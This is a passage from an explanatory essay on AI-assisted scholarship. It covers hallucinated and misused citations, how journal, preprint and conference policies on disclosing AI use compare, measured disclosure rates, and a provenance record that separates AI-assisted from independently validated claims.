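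This method depends on other papers describing the source correctly. If enough authors misdescribe a source in the same way, as some did in the β amyloid literature, a vote among their papers will produce the same mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce collective misconceptions. The method also has the least evidence to use when a source is new or rarely cited, as contrary studies often are.

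There is less evidence from citations that people have labelled as right or wrong. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a detector that scored an AUC of about 0.85 on a collection of such citations. This means that, given one wrong citation and one correct one, it would rate the wrong one as more suspicious about 85% of the time. The detector could help an editor decide which citations to read first, but it is not accurate enough to replace reading them.

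### References that pass every check

A reference list can pass an existence check and still give a hypothesis false support. In Jeong's test, a perfect existence check would have removed about 34 references and kept about 740 real ones that, according to the first AI judge, gave no support.

Even a perfect check for miscitation would not detect one-sided selection. It covers only the references the writer chose, not the studies left out, such as the seven ward trials that found no difference.

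Checking that references exist could make weak support harder to recognise, especially if publishers require it. A fabricated reference is a useful warning, because an author who missed it may not have read the other sources carefully either. An author who deletes whatever a checker flags removes that warning without reading any more of the literature.

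## Rules for separating AI-assisted claims from validated claims

Most leading journals now have a rule about AI, but it usually covers whether the author used AI, not whether anyone checked the claims. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "green wards shorten hospital stays". If a language model suggested the idea, found the papers or wrote the sentence, it is an AI-assisted claim. The term describes how the claim came about and is no reason to believe or doubt it. If the author then asks an AI system to verify the sentence and reports that it passed, it is also an AI-validated claim. It becomes an independently validated claim only when someone checks it against sources, data or a proof without relying on the system that produced it, for instance by reading the ward trials.

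Readers can easily mistake an AI-validated claim for an independently validated one. A second agent that searches the same documents as the first, as in Zhu and colleagues' test, can accept the same false claims. A human check isn't always independent either, because a co-author who reads only a model's summaries of the ward trials will miss whatever the model left out. But a computer program can validate a claim independently if it works completely differently from the model, as programs that check mathematical proofs do.

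### Rules that mainly require disclosure

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says authors should explain in the cover letter and in the paper how they used AI, and its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says they should name the tool and its purpose. The committee tells authors to review AI output carefully but doesn't require them to report what they reviewed. The guidance to authors names a consequence only for failing to disclose AI use, which may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

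The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on how to handle misconduct, expects authors to state which AI tool they used and how, and holds them fully responsible for the content. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that undisclosed AI involvement is a form of misrepresentation that can justify retracting a paper under COPE's newer guidelines.

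Disclosure rules don't reliably separate authors who use sources carefully from those who don't. Someone who reads every source but doesn't disclose that a chatbot restructured the text may break the rules. Someone who discloses the chatbot but cites the paper about calmness as evidence of shorter stays has complied, although an editor could still object to the miscitation.

The declarations often reveal little. Editage's *2026 Lancet AI Guidelines*, from a company that helps authors prepare manuscripts, quotes a typical one: "ChatGPT was used for reference formatting purposes only." The retracted PNAS commentary could truthfully have included much the same statement about Copilot, despite its invented references. *Generative AI policies for journals*, from the publisher Elsevier, recommends a fuller statement in which authors confirm that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed",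 but they decide how much review was needed.

PNAS requires authors to disclose AI use in the methods section, or in the acknowledgements if there isn't one, according to Manusights' *PNAS AI Policy*. The *Lancet* journals ask for more. Editage reports that their authors must document the tool and version, its purpose, and how far they reviewed its output, and must keep their prompts, which editors can request. An editor who read a prompt such as "find trials showing that green wards shorten stays" would see that the search may have been one-sided. The editor would still have to take the authors' word for how far they reviewed the output.

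Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for research integrity at the *Lancet* journals, told 林 (2026, *追问“幽灵文献”*) that the journals will reject a paper with inappropriate hallucinated references even if they had initially accepted it, and may contact the authors' institution if the problem is widespread. The journals screen references with software, but Kleinert said that existing tools cannot always recognise convincing fakes.

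The JAMA Network, another group of medical journals, has banned authors from using AI to generate or format references under its August 2026 rules, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Authors should use ordinary reference software instead, which would have prevented the errors in the PNAS commentary. They may still search the literature with AI if they disclose it and verify the results. An author could therefore ask an agent for favourable ward trials, read the three it finds and enter them into reference software without breaking the rule about references.

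### Rules that penalise unchecked references

In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for failing to check AI output. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich wrote on arXiv's behalf that if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that AI output went unchecked, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments, such as a note to fill in the real numbers.

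arXiv's penalty is a one-year ban. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that after the ban, some authors must get their work through peer review before posting it, typically for three papers. Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to the submission. However, arXiv would leave a collaboration of thousands to identify and punish whoever posted the paper.

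The arXiv rule rightly focuses on whether the authors checked the AI output. But moderators can act only on evidence visible in the manuscript, so they will seldom catch miscitation or one-sided selection of sources.

Machine-learning conferences combine disclosure with penalties. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR requires every paper to include a section on AI use, and it lists common research tasks and states whether authors must disclose AI help with each. Readers could then tell whether a model formatted a paper's tables or formulated its proofs. ICLR says its organisers can reject a paper without review for breaking the rules on AI. Software flagged citations in about 1,000 submissions to the 2026 meeting, and the programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill that they rejected any submission found to contain hallucinated references. ICLR also says that reviewers who post a very poor review with hallucinated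 references can have their own papers rejected.

The organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track used a commercial AI-text detector. They rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) and requested evidence of "substantial human engagement" for another 123. This policy concerns who wrote the argument, so it does not address a position paper written entirely by a person that cites only the studies in its favour.

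Journal publishers disagree about how serious a fake reference is. Spokespeople told Naddaf and Quill that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, whereas Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct. Wiley may simply ask the author to clarify minor problems. The journal Polar Research permanently rejects the paper unless the authors can show that the references are real.

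*人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现* (岳, 2026) describes statements that three Chinese publications issued within three days in October 2026. The history journal *史林* prohibits authors from using AI-generated references they have not verified. A preprint platform for music research prohibits authors from using AI to generate a paper's core theory, original ideas or main conclusions.

The engineering journal *科学技术与工程* has the broadest rule. It treats four practices as fabrication of references, which it considers serious misconduct:

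- inventing a work or its publication details
- citing a real work for something it does not contain, in a deliberate attempt to support an argument
- listing large numbers of works that the authors have not read
- presenting a second-hand citation as a direct one, or altering details of the source

This covers several practices that no database search would detect. The ban on disguised second-hand citations also addresses one way a claim like the β amyloid belief can spread. As penalties, the journal will reject or retract the paper and bar everyone involved from submitting to any of its parent society's journals for three to five years, or permanently. It may also inform their employers and funders.

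The rule on miscitation covers only "deliberate" miscitation. Baethge and Jergas found major errors in about 8% of citations in medical journals, so a paper with 50 citations would have four on average. Most of these errors are probably unintentional, and an editor will seldom be able to prove otherwise. An author who reads the three favourable ward trials, describes them correctly and cites only those trials would break none of the four prohibitions.

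### The standard for evidence reviews

Systematic reviews carry the strictest burden of proof. In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025), Cochrane and three similar organisations support the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. More than 30 people from evidence organisations developed RAISE, starting with a survey that drew 164 responses, according to a presentation at the National Academies.

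According to the UBC Wiki's summary of the statement, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the review's rigour. A person must oversee the work, and reviewers must fully report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether to include a trial in the review. Developers of AI tools should publish enough information for reviewers to decide whether a tool is suitable.

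These requirements separate assistance from validation more clearly than a journal's disclosure form does. Systematic reviewers also normally set their search methods and selection criteria in advance, which partly protects against one-sided selection. But even a good tool can miss relevant trials in a particular review. Suppose a search tool finds 95% of relevant trials in tests, and a review should contain ten. If the misses are independent, the tool has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding all ten. In the other 40% of such reviews, it misses at least one trial, which could be one that contradicts the hypothesis.

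| Organisation | What authors must declare or avoid | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Declare the tool, its purpose and how they used it | Authors | Correction; nondisclosure may count as misconduct |
| COPE | Declare the tool and how they used it | Authors | Possible retraction for undisclosed AI involvement |
| *Lancet* journals | Declare the tool, its purpose and the extent of their review | Authors, then editors with screening software | Rejection; possible contact with the institution |
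| PNAS | Declare AI use in the methods or acknowledgements | Authors | Retraction, in the case of the commentary |
| arXiv | Avoid submitting unchecked AI output | Authors; software and readers report failures | One-year ban, sometimes followed by a peer-review requirement |
| ICLR | Declare AI use by research task | Authors; the organisers screen citations | Rejection without review |
| Cochrane and partners | Declare any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement | Reviewers, who must show that rigour has not suffered | None in the statement's key messages |
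| *科学技术与工程* | Avoid invented, deliberately misused or unread references | Editors investigate | Retraction and a ban of three years or more |

### What journal policies have changed

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, tested whether AI policies affect how authors write. They classified the policies in force in January 2025 at 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citation impact. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure and 1,529 had no policy they could identify. They then used word frequencies, much as Liang and colleagues did, to estimate the share of AI-written text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025.

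The share rose steeply from 2023 and grew no faster in journals without a policy than in journals with one. Three other detection methods gave similar results. PNAS published the study in February 2026.

He and Bu acknowledge that they did not know when each journal adopted its policy. This is an important weakness in the comparison because some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers. Disclosure rules also aren't meant to reduce AI use, so few of these journals had the goal implied by "fail to curb" in the paper's title. The study did not measure whether authors check AI output more carefully under such rules, which matters more for hypothesis laundering. Someone could test this by comparing rates of hallucinated references before and after journals adopted their policies, but no one appears to have done so.

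He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76, about 0.1%, that disclosed help from AI with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, when the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high. That ratio gives only a rough idea of the gap between use and disclosure because it compares a share of text with a share of papers. Some accounts, including Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), nevertheless describe it as one disclosure for every 40 papers that used AI.

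The 0.1% disclosure rate is probably too low. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but they also found that many journals have authors put the statement in a separate section before the references. Elsevier's template also has a separate section for the statement.

About two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that have one (70%). If journals with and without a policy published similar numbers of papers on average, authors disclosed AI use about equally often whether or not the journal required it.

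Journals that ask about AI use at submission get more disclosures, but far fewer than surveys of AI use suggest. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% for manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. Authors who disclosed AI use to the JAMA Network most often mentioned correcting or refining language (68%). Many who disclosed nothing may have used AI only for basic grammar, which some journals exempt. Alex Glynn, who questioned the productivity surveys, told Bradford that publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends.

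Disclosure is so rare that readers cannot assume a paper without an AI statement was written without AI. They also cannot tell from a statement about language editing whether the author opened the sources.

### Objections to stricter rules

Editors and reviewers might doubt the originality of authors who disclose AI use, while authors who stay silent run little risk because nobody can prove that a particular text came from a model. He and Bu suggest this as a reason for the low disclosure rates, although they did not survey authors. Requiring a statement from everyone, as ICLR does, should make an honest one less conspicuous. Journals could also ask all authors to state who read the main sources. Careful AI users could answer without embarrassment, and the question would also apply to miscitations by people who did not use a chatbot.

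Checking also takes time, and small teams have the least of it. At 15 minutes per reference, one author would need more than 12 hours to confirm that 50 sources support the claims they are cited for. Particle News reports that some researchers call arXiv's rule impractical because they cannot easily verify sources in other languages and specialties. The rule also treats small and large teams unequally. If three people submit a paper with a hallucinated reference, all three risk suspension, but in a collaboration of thousands, most members do not.

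Publishers could run automated reference checks before peer review, as the *Lancet* audit team recommends, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. These checks are the easiest part of the work, though someone still has to examine the false alarms. Authors would then have more time to read the few sources their conclusions depend on. An author who cannot read one of those sources, because of its language or technical content, has a good reason to find a co-author who can.

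A one-year ban for a single reference may also be too harsh. If Topaz had posted the manuscript he had checked repeatedly on arXiv, the moderators could have treated the one false reference he missed as proof that he had checked nothing. He told Retraction Watch that he favours retraction when false references are central to a paper's conclusions, but correction when there are only one or two and the findings don't depend on them. This seems fairer, and it would focus editors on the references that matter most. But an editor would have to read the paper to decide which references those are, whereas anyone can confirm that a work does not exist.

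Finally, authors and editors may assume they have done enough once they confirm that every reference exists. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI tools built for academic search and concluded that such tools almost never invent references but still cite real papers for claims those papers do not support. Checking that references exist is still useful because it removes invented evidence with little effort. After this check, a journal could accurately label a paper "all references exist", but "references verified" would suggest to readers that someone had compared the claims with the sources.

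### Why mathematics has an easier test

The Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released that October came with proof code that a computer can check. Such code states the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, so a claim produced entirely by AI can be independently validated within minutes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and a mathematician has to follow the arguments in the other 55% of the manuscripts.

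STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, instead requires every paper submitted to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. An explanation shows that a person understands the argument but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it.

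Journals in other fields could adopt the STOC requirement. An author who cites ten ward trials should be able to explain how each one measured length of stay and why seven found no difference. Anyone who had read only a summary would struggle to answer follow-up questions.

Software can't verify that green wards shorten hospital stays the way Lean verifies a mathematical proof. It can confirm that the cited trials exist, that the arithmetic is right and that the analysis code produces the published table. But the claim also depends on what happened in the hospitals. Staff may have assigned healthier patients to the green rooms, for example, and no logical check of the paper would reveal that.

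A theorem that follows from certain premises still follows when more are added, so a reader can check its proof without knowing what the author left out. With evidence from trials, though, omitted studies can reverse the conclusion, as they did in the example of the 20 ward studies. A reader therefore can't fully check an empirical claim by examining only the evidence its author presents.

A second team can test an empirical claim by repeating the search, reanalysing the data or running a new trial. Each of these would catch different errors, so independent validation is always partial, and "validated" means little unless the author also states what was checked.

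### A record of where one claim came from

An author could provide this information in a provenance record, a short account of how a claim arose and what people did to test it. ICLR's list of research tasks does part of this, but it covers only what the AI did. The imaginary record below is for the claim that green wards shorten hospital stays.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who proposed the claim? | The researcher, on 2 March, before any search. A language model later changed "may shorten" to "shorten", and the researcher changed it back. |
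| What did they search? | An AI agent searched the web on 3 March and returned three trials. The researcher searched PubMed and a register of clinical trials on 5 March. All the queries are in an appendix. |
| What counter-evidence did they seek? | A librarian looked for trials that found no difference, and so did the agent in a separate session. They found seven. The register also lists a completed trial with no published results. |
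| Who read the sources? | The researcher read all ten trials in full. A colleague compared the draft's main sentences with the sources and removed a citation to a paper about calmness. |
| What did they test? | Nobody collected new data. A statistician combined the ten published results. Stays were 0.1 days shorter in green wards, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 days shorter to 0.1 days longer. |

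On the evening of 3 March, the claim looked strong because the agent had found three real trials with favourable results. A second model could have confirmed that each trial supported the sentence, which would have made the claim AI-validated. The author could have disclosed all of this and complied fully with a typical journal policy. But the entries on counter-evidence and reading would have been blank, and an editor could have seen from them that nobody had looked for the other seven trials.

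The completed record supports only a more modest claim than the original, that ten published trials do not clearly show an effect on length of stay. People have checked this claim against the sources without relying on the agent, so it is validated as a description of the published trials. Whether green paint has a small effect is still unknown, because the confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 0.3 days and one trial is missing.

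Keeping a record like this for every sentence in a paper would take far too long. Reading ten trials might take ten hours, which is reasonable for the claim in the title but not for background remarks. An editor could ask for a record of only the one or two claims the conclusion depends on, and have software check the remaining references.

Authors could also fill in the record dishonestly, or have a language model write a plausible one afterwards. Someone who ran the agent ten times could report only the most favourable run. Dated search logs and saved conversations would make this harder, especially if the author had to deposit them before writing the paper. Journals could then compare the record with the logs for a random sample of papers.
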